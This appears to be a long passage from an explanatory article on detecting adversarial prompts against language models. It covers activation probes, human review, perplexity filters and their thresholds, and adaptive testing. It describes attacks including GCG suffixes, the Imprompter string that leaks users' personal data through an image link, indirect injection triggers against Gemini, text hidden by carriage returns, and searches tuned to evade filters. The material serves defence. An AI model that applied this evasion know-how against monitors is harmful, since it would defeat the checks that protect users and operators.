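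Published scores can hide such failures. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. MTK's AUROC for the template attack on Llama 2 was 0.94, yet MTK caught only 11% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. It caught all the attacks when it flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts. A buyer needs the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, measured on prompts like those the system will receive.

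Probes can also fail on new kinds of attack. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites work by Wang and others in which probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data but had learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and failed to generalise. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, tested probes on collections of prompts left out of training. Adding a short instruction to classify the user's message, and reading the activations after it, raised the AUROC by up to about four percentage points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" on this measure, so the improvement doesn't show that the probe has learned what makes a request harmful.

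Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published attacks, so none of their detection rates cover an attacker who knows about the detector. They cite earlier work in which attackers evaded this kind of monitor by optimising against the model's internal activations.

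## Reviewing prompts by eye

Detectors that read activations need access to the model's internals, but a person who finds a strange prompt in a log or an email usually has only the text. They may want to know whether it looks odd, whether it is an attack, and what it will make the model do. A correct answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

The prompt "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" helps a model classify film reviews and isn't an attack. Anyone can see that it is odd, but nobody could tell its purpose from the words. Geiping and colleagues write that their string, which makes Llama 2 recite a particular number, would never fool a person, but that a person couldn't anticipate the model's response either. They didn't test this on readers, and few studies have tested what people can learn from looking at such strings.

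### Picking out the important tokens afterwards

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina and three colleagues reviewed their own ten-token prompts by eye, marking each token as important or unimportant for producing the output. They then compared these labels with the number of substitutes each token had in their replacement test.

The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes. For the rest, their article gives a median of 15, but the detailed table in its appendix gives 35. I think 35 is probably right, because 15 is also the median for all tokens together, and the median for the unimportant ones should be higher.

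| Type of token | Median substitutes, marked important | Median substitutes, marked unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 35 |
| Words and word pieces | 2 | 23 |
| Symbols, digits and code | 13.5 | 83 |

Their reported averages imply that they marked about 41% of words and word pieces as important, but only about 10% of symbols. Part of the overall gap therefore comes from their preference for words, which have fewer substitutes anyway. But the gap is still large among words alone, so the labels reflect more than that preference.

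The four also agreed with each other fairly well. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four gave the same label 63.3% of the time, and at least three did so 89.8% of the time. If each had marked a third of the tokens at random, those figures would have been about 21% and 70%.

This is decent evidence that the prompts aren't completely opaque, but it doesn't show that people can predict the output, because the labellers could see it. One prompt contains "State TERis Railroad serves" and leads to "the city of Terre Haute, Indiana." "TER" and "Railroad" stand out to a reader who knows the output, but someone who saw only the prompt might guess that the model would name a place with a railway, and probably not which one.

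The output of some prompts would be easier to guess. From a prompt that ends with "forests constitute reliable leaving habitats", a reader could probably guess the gist of the continuation, "for many species of birds and mammals". But these prompts were made for a base model. A suffix aimed at a chat model doesn't have to lead straight into the reply, so its ending may reveal less about what the reply will be.

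To test whether readers can predict a prompt's output, researchers could show them the prompt and four possible continuations without revealing which is the real one. They could then compare how often readers choose correctly with the 25% expected by chance. The readers would have to be people who hadn't made the prompts.

### What informed reviewers noticed

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people spot attacks, though in a different setting. Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and these attacks were meant to raise the grades. Sixteen annotators with relevant expertise, who knew which attacks were possible, read 400 answers from Command R7B, a small chat model from Cohere, and labelled each one as attacked or not attacked.

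Five of the attacks altered an answer the model had already written. One of these, the "universal" attack, added the same phrase to every answer. An earlier research team had found the phrase by adding one word at a time, each time keeping the word that most improved the grades.

The sixth attack added a preamble, a set of instructions that the chat model reads before the question, instead of editing the answer. A second model, trained for the purpose, wrote the preamble, and Command R7B then answered with it in place. The annotators saw the answers but not the preambles.

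The researchers also tried a filter that measures perplexity over ten tokens at a time. They set it to flag at most 5% of unattacked answers.

| What the attack did | Flagged by annotators | Flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that most people would give the answer top marks | 100% | 7% |
| Added the universal phrase | 97% | 96% |
| Added an invented book citation | 96% | 12% |
| Added a request to improve the answer, then a polished version | 95% | 34% |
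| Made the answer longer | 49% | 9% |
| Used a preamble | 14% | 10% |
| Nothing (false alarms) | 12% | up to 5% |

People and the filter were good at different things. A sentence claiming that most readers would give an answer top marks has low perplexity because it is fluent English, but it is strange to find in an answer. The annotators caught every sentence of this kind. A reviewer can notice that a sentence is out of place, which this filter could not measure.

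The universal phrase is the closest example here to an optimised prompt, since a search program chose its words. But the search used whole words and no gradients, so the phrase lacks the mixture of scripts and symbols found in many GCG strings. The 97% figure also comes from one phrase repeated across many answers. Each annotator read 25 answers, probably including three or four with the phrase, and anyone who noticed it once could recognise it again. The result therefore doesn't give a detection rate for unfamiliar strings.

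The preamble result is close to the false alarm rate. If the researchers divided the 400 answers evenly among the seven conditions, each had about 57, and the difference between 14% and 12% is one answer. There may have been little to notice, since human graders who didn't know about the attack gave answers written with a preamble an average of 6.24 out of 10, compared with 6.22 for the others. The AI judge's average rose from 7.29 without a preamble to 7.93 with one.

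Reviewers might have done better if they had seen the preambles. In other versions of the experiment, some preambles were apparently meaningless sequences of characters, which anyone would find odd. Reading only the answer may not be enough, so a reviewer should see everything that went into the model, including text added by the operator or by other software.

These reviewers also had a false alarm rate of 12%, so they would flag 120 of every 1,000 harmless answers, even though they had expertise and knew what to look for.

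### Attacks that don't look odd

Reviewers can also miss an attack because it looks normal to them. In one example from Geiping and colleagues, a 256-token string of Chinese characters makes Llama 2 return a web address. Only a reader of Chinese would recognise the string as gibberish. It follows a fixed request, "Please, translate the following Chinese sentence", so the whole prompt looks like a reasonable request for translation.

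It is also what a reviewer might do to check the text. If the reviewer asks the model for a translation and the string is aimed at that model, the check runs the attack. (Geiping and colleagues leave open whether people would click on the resulting link.)

A carriage return, a control character that moves the cursor back to the start of the line, can hide text from a reviewer. In many command-line windows, the text after it overwrites the text before it. If a program prints "abcdef", a carriage return and "XYZ", the screen shows "XYZdef". A longer ending would cover the original completely. Other programs show a line break instead, so two reviewers can open the same log and see different text.

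One string that Geiping and colleagues found consists entirely of non-alphabetic tokens and makes the model end the conversation immediately. It contains a carriage return, so such a window would show only the part after that character. The search can't have selected the carriage return for its effect on the display, because the loss doesn't depend on how the text looks on a screen.

Text can also be invisible. Geiping and colleagues cite a January 2024 demonstration by Riley Goodside in which pasted text carried instructions that the user couldn't see. They also considered building optimised strings from invisible characters, but found it hard to produce realistic attacks that way with existing search programs. Any invisible text in a prompt needs checking, though going by the methods of 2024, it is more likely to be a hidden message that someone wrote than an optimised string.

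### Strings that people paste

People sometimes paste prompts they don't understand because someone told them the prompts work. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a job applicant who looks for a prompt to improve her cover letter and finds an unreadable one on a prompt-sharing website. She pastes it into Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, and gets an empty reply. She assumes it didn't work and tries another.

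In fact, the string has made the chatbot collect personal details from the conversation and put them into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When her browser requests the image, it sends those details to the attacker. The image is a single transparent pixel, so she doesn't see it.

The applicant is invented, but the researchers tested the attack on the real product with 25 conversations. The string made Le Chat produce the image link every time. On average, about 70% of the items in the link were genuine personal details, and the link contained about 41% of the personal details in the conversation. A handwritten plain-English instruction asking for the same thing produced the link 44% of the time.

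Fu and colleagues say that a person can't tell what the string does except by trying it. They didn't show it to any readers, and their evidence that it is unreadable is its perplexity, about 7,500 on a model that gives ordinary text less than 10. They add in a footnote that the string does seem to reveal some of its purpose once you know it. The four labellers had the same benefit of hindsight.

However, a careful user might not need hindsight to reject the string. It contains a web address, which has no obvious use in a prompt for improving a cover letter. That is reason enough not to paste it, even without knowing what the rest does.

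The oddness of the string would be weaker grounds, since people also share optimised prompts for harmless purposes, as Fu and colleagues point out.

Four days after the researchers reported the problem, Mistral fixed it by no longer displaying images from outside addresses. This closed the leak without anyone having to recognise the string. Another affected chatbot, ChatGLM, was still working on a fix in October 2024. The security company Bitdefender (2024) said there was no evidence at that point that criminals had used the technique to steal personal information.

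Visual review can't help when nobody looks at the prompt. Fu and colleagues note that an attacker could put the string in a web page or an email and wait for a user to ask an assistant for a summary. The assistant would then read the string, but the user might never see it.

### A review procedure

These failures suggest a procedure for examining a doubtful prompt. The early steps are cheap and may settle the matter.

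1. Keep an exact copy and display the characters that don't normally show. In the programming language Python, the `ascii()` function prints a carriage return as `\r`. It prints the Cyrillic letter "а", which looks just like the Latin one, as `\u0430`. Use the original log or file, not a pasted copy.

2. Show the token boundaries, using the tokenizer of the model that received the prompt. This reveals whether a strange word is one vocabulary entry or several fragments side by side. If the log includes token numbers, check that the text still splits into the same ones.

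3. List the scripts. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also records which script each letter belongs to, so a program can do this automatically. A change of script in the middle of a word deserves more attention than a change between sentences. The script doesn't identify the language, since Dutch, Polish and Italian all use Latin letters.

4. Ask someone who reads the language to explain the text in their own words. If the text mixes two languages, find someone who uses both. Don't ask the model that the prompt may be aimed at.

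5. Find out where the text came from. The person who sent it may have written it or copied it from somewhere, and they can say what they expected it to do. Compare that with what the text contains.

6. Rerun the prompt in isolation. Use the same version of the model and the same surrounding text, but give it no access to the internet, email or real data.

Before the rerun, the reviewer should add some invented names and addresses to the test conversation, because a string that collects personal details will have nothing to collect in an empty one. The reviewer should also read the model's raw output. In the cover-letter example, the page looked empty, but the raw output contained the link.

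If the model's replies vary, the reviewer should run the test more than once, and should also run the same conversation without the string for comparison. Failed attempts can also be informative. When the strings that Fu and colleagues made didn't work on the two chatbots, the chatbots usually replied with a plain list of keywords, which gives a good idea of what the string was for.

If the rerun produces a strange result, deletion tests can show which tokens are responsible. If it produces nothing unusual, the string may still be an attack, because it might depend on something in the original conversation or work only on another model. A reviewer who can't explain the text and doesn't trust its source can reasonably reject it anyway.

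### People who mix languages or paste code

Many people write text that superficially resembles an optimised prompt. "Can you move my cita to Friday porque tengo que trabajar?" is clear to someone who speaks English and Spanish ("cita" means "appointment", and "porque tengo que trabajar" means "because I have to work"). To someone who reads only English, it may look as senseless as "change questo deal", a fragment of a real optimised prompt. Ordinary Japanese combines three scripts, often with Latin letters as well. A programmer's error log can be mostly brackets, file names and abbreviations.

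Reviewers who don't know the language may flag a bilingual customer's message as gibberish, or pass Chinese gibberish as a real message. The 12% false alarm rate above doesn't measure how often they wrongly flag customers' messages, because it comes from a chatbot's answers to benchmark questions. The rate could be much higher for people who mix languages.

An overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for messages that mix languages. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless messages, 500 of which mix languages. Its reviewers wrongly flag 100 of those 500 and 100 of the other 9,500. The overall rate is 2%, but the rate is 20% for messages that mix languages and about 1% for the rest. A service should calculate separate rates for messages that mix languages and for messages that contain code.

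Refusing a flagged message leaves the user without an answer if the flag was a mistake. A service could instead ask what the user wanted the assistant to do, or answer with the assistant's access to email, files and outside links switched off until someone has checked the message. A user asking a harmless question about an error log would probably not notice the restriction.

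## Setting a perplexity filter

A service that handles thousands of messages an hour can't have people read them all. A cheap alternative is a perplexity filter, a program that calculates each prompt's perplexity and flags those above a threshold. Unmodified GCG strings have such high perplexity that even crude filters catch nearly all of them. Catching them without also flagging ordinary prompts is much harder, and depends on how the operator sets up the filter.

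### The scoring model

The filter needs a language model to supply the probabilities. This scoring model can be the chat model the filter protects, as in the tests by Jain and colleagues. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that using the same model may add no computation, because it calculates the probabilities anyway. An operator who rents a chat model and can't see its probabilities needs a separate scoring model.

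A small model is enough to recognise gibberish among English sentences. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the smallest version of GPT-2 in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. This model has 124 million weights, takes up less than a gigabyte of memory and runs without a graphics processor. On their English test prompts, it separated attacks from ordinary requests as well as a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights did.

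GPT-2 is weaker on languages other than English because its training text was overwhelmingly English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) gives some idea of the effect, although it describes a detector for machine-written text, not attacks. When GPT-2 replaced GPT-Neo, which was trained on a larger and more varied dataset, the detector became worse on multilingual texts and its false positive rate rose by 6.1 percentage points.

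An operator who changes the scoring model also has to reset the threshold. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable. One reason is that models split text differently. Suppose two models give a sentence the same overall probability, e⁻⁶⁰, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30. The first model's perplexity is e³, or about 20, and the second's is e², or about 7.4. The paper proposes N-gram perplexity instead, which comes from a lookup table for short sequences of tokens and so doesn't depend on any particular language model.

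*Broken-Token* (2025) filters prompts without a scoring model. It calculates the average number of characters per token, which is low for encoded text because the tokenizer breaks unfamiliar strings into small pieces. This works well for ciphers but may work less well for optimised prompts, since GCG picks whole vocabulary entries, and some of these, such as "Mediabestanden", are long.

### Whole prompts and windows

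A whole-prompt filter averages over every token, so a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. The effect is easiest to see in nats, the unit for negative natural logarithms of probability. Suppose an optimised string has 20 tokens at 9 nats each:

| Text being scored | Average nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The string after a 15-token request at 3 nats a token | 6.43 | about 620 |
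| A 500-token document at 2.5 nats a token, without the string | 2.50 | about 12 |
| The same document with the string | 2.75 | about 16 |
| Any ten tokens inside the string | 9.00 | about 8,100 |

A threshold of 500 would catch the string when it follows the short request but not when it is in the document. Lowering the threshold to 15 would catch it in both places but would also flag a lot of normal writing.

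A windowed filter calculates perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest value. Jain and colleagues split each prompt into consecutive ten-token chunks. A 20-token string always fills at least one chunk completely, but a shorter string may straddle two chunks, where the surrounding text dilutes its effect on perplexity. Overlapping windows solve this without running the scoring model again, because they reuse the same probabilities.

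Taking the highest figure makes false positives more likely for long prompts, because they have more windows. If one ordinary window in 500 exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, a 20-token prompt with two windows has a 0.4% chance of being flagged, while a 500-token prompt with 50 windows has a 9.5% chance. An operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest window figure from each complete prompt, and check the false positive rate separately for long prompts.

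A single high window is also weak evidence of an optimised string, because one unusual name or product code can cause it. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that instead looks for a sustained rise in entropy, the scoring model's uncertainty about each next token. The detector keeps a running total of how far entropy exceeds its level in the operator's fixed instructions. This total falls back after an isolated spike but keeps growing while entropy stays high.

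### Labelling individual tokens

Hu and colleagues also look for sustained stretches, but their method labels each token as ordinary or adversarial. It picks the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

- a token labelled ordinary costs its surprise in nats under the scoring model;
- a token labelled adversarial costs log V + μ, where V is the number of printable tokens;
- each change of label between neighbouring tokens costs λ.

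The log V term comes from assuming that an attacker draws tokens at random from the printable vocabulary. By default, λ is 20 and μ is −1. If V is 50,000, the penalty for an adversarial label is about 9.8 nats.

Suppose a prompt ends in 20 tokens at 12 nats each. Labelling them ordinary gives a total penalty of 240. Labelling them adversarial gives 216, made up of 196 for the tokens and 20 for the one change of label, so the program flags them. A single rare word at 15 nats in the middle of a sentence has a penalty of 15 if labelled ordinary but about 50 if labelled adversarial, because the label has to change twice. The program therefore doesn't flag it. The method still has a threshold, which depends on V and μ. At 9 nats a token, the 20-token string would have a penalty of only 180 as ordinary text, and the program wouldn't flag it.

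The scoring model has no context for the first token of a prompt, so the program often flagged that token wrongly. Hu and colleagues therefore gave it the same penalty under both labels.

The method correctly classified all 214 test requests, of which 107 contained GCG strings and 107 were plain English. The sample is too small to establish a low false positive rate, since zero errors in 107 ordinary prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, or 28,000 false alarms per million prompts. The ordinary requests also contained no code, error logs or foreign languages.

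The labels are probably most useful to a reviewer, since they show where to look in a long prompt. With the default settings, the program marked 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked were adversarial. A second version gives probabilities instead of labels, and for one prompt it put the chance of no adversarial text at about 10⁻²⁷. Such figures overstate the certainty because the calculation considers only two explanations, text that GPT-2 expects and random tokens. A paragraph of Thai could therefore also get a tiny probability of being harmless.

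### The threshold

In 2023, Jain and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of perplexity filters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those prompts. These thresholds ensured that neither filter flagged an AdvBench request unless it had an optimised string attached.

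The windowed filter caught every unmodified GCG prompt. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of those tested with ChatGLM and none of those tested with the other four models.

The researchers then ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for evaluating chat models. On average, 93.7% of these passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. The table shows the share that each filter wrongly flagged:

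| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed false positive rate was more than six times as high with Guanaco as with ChatGLM, even though the procedure and the prompts were the same. This may be partly because each threshold depends on a single prompt, the one in AdvBench with the highest perplexity under the scoring model. Adding or removing one unusual request could change the threshold considerably. The procedure also ensures that harmful requests in plain English get through, which is fine for a filter meant only to catch gibberish, but it doesn't limit false positives on prompts outside AdvBench.

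The operator can set the threshold more directly by choosing a tolerable false positive rate and finding the matching perplexity in a sample of ordinary prompts. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a threshold at the 100th highest perplexity gives a rate of about 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth highest, which a handful of unusual prompts can change substantially, so lower rates require larger samples. The operator should then check the rate on a second sample from a later week.

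### How many flags are attacks

Even a filter that catches every attack can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks, and its filter catches all 100. The number of false alarms then depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Ordinary prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 8.87% (windowed average above) | about 88,700 | 0.1% |
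| 6.29% (whole-prompt average above) | about 62,900 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.04% | about 400 | 20% |

Checking every prompt flagged by the windowed filter, at one minute each, would take nearly 1,500 hours and find 100 attacks. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attacks made up 1% of prompts, about a tenth of the same filter's flags would be correct. An operator who doesn't know the attack rate can estimate it by checking a random sample of flagged prompts.

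### Adding length

Very short prompts are a common source of false alarms. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 137, rising to 1,045 when the last word is misspelled as "goodd". Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so a typo affects it much more in a four-word sentence than in a long message.

Attacks with optimised suffixes, by contrast, are never very short, because they contain a full request and usually about 20 more tokens. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used this difference. They generated GCG prompts for 67 harmful requests and collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. All the relevant attacks had a GPT-2 perplexity above 200, and most were above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.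 They then trained a classifier using only each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

They report F2 scores, which count a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × attacks caught / (5 × attacks caught + 4 × attacks missed + false alarms)

The test set contained 359 GCG attacks and about 26,000 ordinary prompts. Working backwards from the published scores gives a rough number of false alarms for each method:

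| Method | F2 on GCG attacks | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag perplexity above 400 | 87.0% | about 270 |
| Flag perplexity above 1,000 | 91.6% | a few dozen |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 99.1% | 1 |

Adding length as a second measure removed nearly all the false alarms, and the filter still caught 355 of the 359 attacks. Measuring length takes almost no computation.

The classifier may perform worse in a real service. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single collection of training instructions, and only about 4% were typed by people in conversation with a chatbot. The attacks were also similar to each other, because GCG produced 20 suffixes for each request. Unless the researchers kept each request's suffixes together when they split the data, the classifier was tested on attacks very similar to those it had trained on. It would probably do worse on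 attacks from a different search method, or on an optimised string with no request in front of it. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test, which had the low perplexity of normal English.

Some one-word messages, such as "yes", "Continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. A filter needs an explicit rule for these. Giving the scoring model the previous messages may help with short replies in general, since "Continue" is unsurprising after an unfinished answer.

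### Code and other languages

An operator should set the threshold using ordinary prompts like those the service receives, including the kinds that tend to have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in short prompts that contained non-English words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Alshaalan and Rodrigues add technical documentation and specialist jargon to the list. Shi and colleagues expect more false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics, and doubt that one threshold can suit every topic.

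Measured rates are scarce. Alon and Kamfonas included 10,000 coding prompts but give no separate false positive rate for them. Shi and colleagues measured theirs on emails, so their remark about code is a prediction. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter that companies can install, says the filter is intended only for English and will give "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code", but doesn't say how many more. The increase of 6.1 points in *Luminol-AIDetect* comes from a different task and mixes the effect of language with other differences between the two scoring models.

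None of these works gives a rate for messages that mix languages, although such messages may be the hardest case. The scoring model assigns a low probability to each switch of language, even if it predicts both languages well. This raises the message's perplexity, and a short message has few other tokens to bring the average down.

As with human reviewers, an operator will have to measure these rates on a separate sample for each common language. The samples needn't be huge to reveal a serious problem. If the filter flags none of 300 harmless Spanish messages, the true rate for such messages is probably below 1%. If it flags 60, the threshold is wrong for Spanish. Setting a separate threshold for each language could help, but it requires a program that identifies the language first, and that program is most likely to fail on mixed messages and gibberish.

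### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

The tests above covered text that users type. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model fetches, such as an email. The hidden text, which they call a trigger, was meant to make Gemini send a user's passport number to the attacker. All the personal data was invented.

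The researchers generated triggers in three ways. Beam Search adds a suffix of random tokens, much like a GCG string. Actor Critic and TAP produce readable instructions. For Gemini 1.5, they ran the filter on the email alone and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails. For Gemini 2.0, they used calendar entries instead of emails, again with a 1% false positive rate.

| Test | Beam Search | Actor Critic | TAP |
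|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: triggers caught | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro: triggers caught | 68.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0: success of best trigger, no filter | 98.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0: success of best trigger, with filter | 97.8% | 65.4% | 99.8% |

On Gemini 1.5, the filter caught 68.75% of the unreadable triggers and none of the readable ones, as expected, since perplexity measures fluency. Among filters with different window sizes, a 20-token window worked best, catching 81% of triggers with no false positives and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The samples were probably very small, since 68.75% is 11 out of 16, and 81% and 90.5% are 17 and 19 out of 21. With only 16 triggers, the true detection rate on Gemini 1.5 could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%.

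The two rows for Gemini 2.0 use a different measure from the others, so they aren't directly comparable, even though their results look much worse, including for unreadable triggers. They give the success rate of the single best trigger the attacker found, counting an attempt as successful only if the filter missed it. A filter can catch most triggers and still do badly on this measure, because the attacker needs only one good trigger to get through. If a filter had a 70% chance of catching each of 16 triggers independently, it would catch all of them only about 0.3% of the time.

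The best-trigger measure matters more when an attacker can make and test several triggers. The share of triggers caught matters more when an attacker sends one string without testing it against the filter, or copies one from a website. Shi and colleagues didn't include the filter in the search that produced all these triggers, so the Gemini 2.0 figures don't depend on any deliberate attempt to lower perplexity.

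The filter reduced the success of Actor Critic's best trigger by about 31 percentage points, which is odd for an attack that produces natural language. Perhaps its most effective triggers contained unusual text, and the filter left only weaker ones.

### The defaults in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's filter is part of NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding safety checks to chatbots. Its documentation gives two default thresholds, one of which is for optimised strings. For this check, the filter uses GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt separately, and flags the prompt if either is above 1,845.65.

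The developers chose this number by generating 50 prompts with GCG and taking the second-lowest perplexity among them. They report that the filter detects 49 of the 50, but that result follows from how they set the threshold and doesn't test the filter. The false positive rate of 0.04%, measured on harmless prompts in three public collections and 1,000 examples from a fourth, is more informative. At that rate, the filter would raise about 400 false alarms per million harmless prompts. For an English-language service with similar traffic, that is low enough for people to check the flags by hand.

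The filter checks only text with more than 20 words, counting words by the spaces between them. It therefore skips the very short prompts that caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas, which may partly explain the low false positive rate. A long message in Chinese or Japanese, which are normally written without spaces, may count as only a few words and also go unchecked. Because the filter looks at the two ends of the text, it could miss a string in the middle of a pasted document.

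The other default check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79, so it picks out long, fluent text. A prompt of length 1,800 with a perplexity of 15 scores 120 and gets flagged, while one of length 200 with a perplexity of 2,000 scores 0.1. The check suits handwritten jailbreaks, which are often long, but can't detect gibberish. NVIDIA reports that it catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks in its data and wrongly flags 7.44% of other prompts, many of which resembled system prompts. An operator who turned on both checks to catch optimised strings would get nearly all the false alarms from this one.

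According to the documentation, if the separate server that runs the filter is unreachable or too slow, NeMo Guardrails lets the prompt through without telling the user. An operator who doesn't monitor the server may therefore not notice that the protection has gone. The choice of hardware could matter, because in NVIDIA's tests the server took an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

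### What to do with flagged prompts

Refusing every flagged prompt is the simplest response, but Jain and colleagues consider it unworkable for their own filter because it would turn away about one ordinary user in ten. They suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags as one of several signs that an account is malicious.

A second check can considerably increase the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. The windowed filter produced 88,700 false alarms and caught 100 attacks. If a slower detector then caught 90% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts, about 980 flags would remain, and 90 of them would be attacks. That is 9%, up from 0.1%. The real improvement could be smaller, because an ordinary prompt odd enough to trigger the first check may also trigger the second. A detector that uses the model's activations would therefore need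 testing on prompts the filter has already flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

Another option is to have a second model paraphrase the prompt before the chat model sees it. An optimised string depends on its exact tokens, which a paraphrase is unlikely to preserve, while a plain request should keep its meaning. Paraphrasing sometimes makes the model's answers worse, so Jain and colleagues recommend combining it with detection. Paraphrasing only the prompts that a filter flags limits both this harm and the delay to those prompts. Shi and colleagues note that a filter can run while the chat model is already answering, but a paraphrase has to be finished before the model starts.

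A perplexity filter tends to wrongly flag the kinds of prompt that paraphrasing damages. A reworded error log may lose the line that matters, and a reworded web address won't work. For these prompts, it is safer to leave the text alone and restrict what the assistant can access.

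## Testing a filter against fluent optimised prompts

Catching every unmodified GCG string is an easy test for a perplexity filter, because GCG's loss ignores perplexity and the search does nothing to keep it low. Someone who knows about the filter can add evading it to the search objective. A static test uses prompts made without the defence in place. In an adaptive test, the testers include the defence in the search, then measure how many of the resulting prompts still work.

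Testing a model with old prompts can give very different results from testing it with prompts optimised against it. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in emails and other fetched data. Shi and colleagues first tested it with 1,799 prompts containing triggers made for Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers ran the searches again on Gemini 2.5, the best trigger from TAP, which writes readable instructions, succeeded in 94.6% of calendar tests. The tasks differed, so the new searches may not explain the whole gap, but the old prompts alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

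An adaptive test can mislead too if the search is weak. Shi and colleagues also included their perplexity filter in the searches against Gemini 2.0. The table gives the success rate of the best trigger, with the filter running in both cases.

| Search method | Search ignored the filter | Search included the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 65.4% | 75.0% |
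| TAP (readable) | 99.8% | 62.4% |

Two of the three methods did worse when the search took the filter into account. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give the search a poor signal while remaining just as easy to fool. A real attacker can use either kind of trigger, so the higher figure in each row is the relevant one.

### The 2023 test

Jain and colleagues ran an early adaptive test of perplexity filters. They added perplexity to GCG's loss, so the search had to lower perplexity while making the target output likely, and they varied the weight on perplexity. On 100 harmful requests, the attack weakened quickly as this weight increased. At high enough weights, requests with an optimised string succeeded less often than requests with no string.

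The windowed filter was harder to evade than the whole-prompt filter. Just before the attack stopped being useful, almost all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

Jain and colleagues concluded that, "with currently available optimizers", the filter worked even against an attacker who knew all about it. The qualification turned out to matter, because if the filter worked only because GCG was bad at finding strings that are both fluent and effective, a better optimizer would get past it.

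### Fluent prompts that still work

Later searches did find fluent strings that work. As a harmless example, *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extends GCG to search for fluent prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model, such as a single neuron. The search aims for the best trade-offs between fluency and activation, meaning prompts that no other prompt beats on both.

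Several attacks produce readable optimised prompts. One version of AutoDAN writes a suffix from left to right and chooses each new token for its readability as well as its effect on the target. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write the suffix. The unreadable output of early searches therefore comes from what they optimised, not from optimisation in general.

A perplexity filter can also miss fluent attacks that were not designed to evade it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a test on 3,000 records of attacks that work through the meaning of their wording. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The study treats this as a failure of deployment, not design, because the filter's inventors had said that it doesn't catch prompts written by people. That is fair to the inventors, but an operator who relied on the filter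 alone would have had no warning of the 346 jailbreaks.

### Comparing attacks under one limit

Success rates are hard to compare when some attacks produce gibberish and others produce English. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, applies the same threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do, to all of them. The attacker can send a single message, and no eight-token stretch of it may exceed a fixed N-gram perplexity.

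The researchers used bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. They counted how often each pair occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

They add one to every pair's count, so that a pair missing from the text doesn't get a probability of zero. Eight tokens contain seven pairs, and the perplexity of the stretch is

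perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

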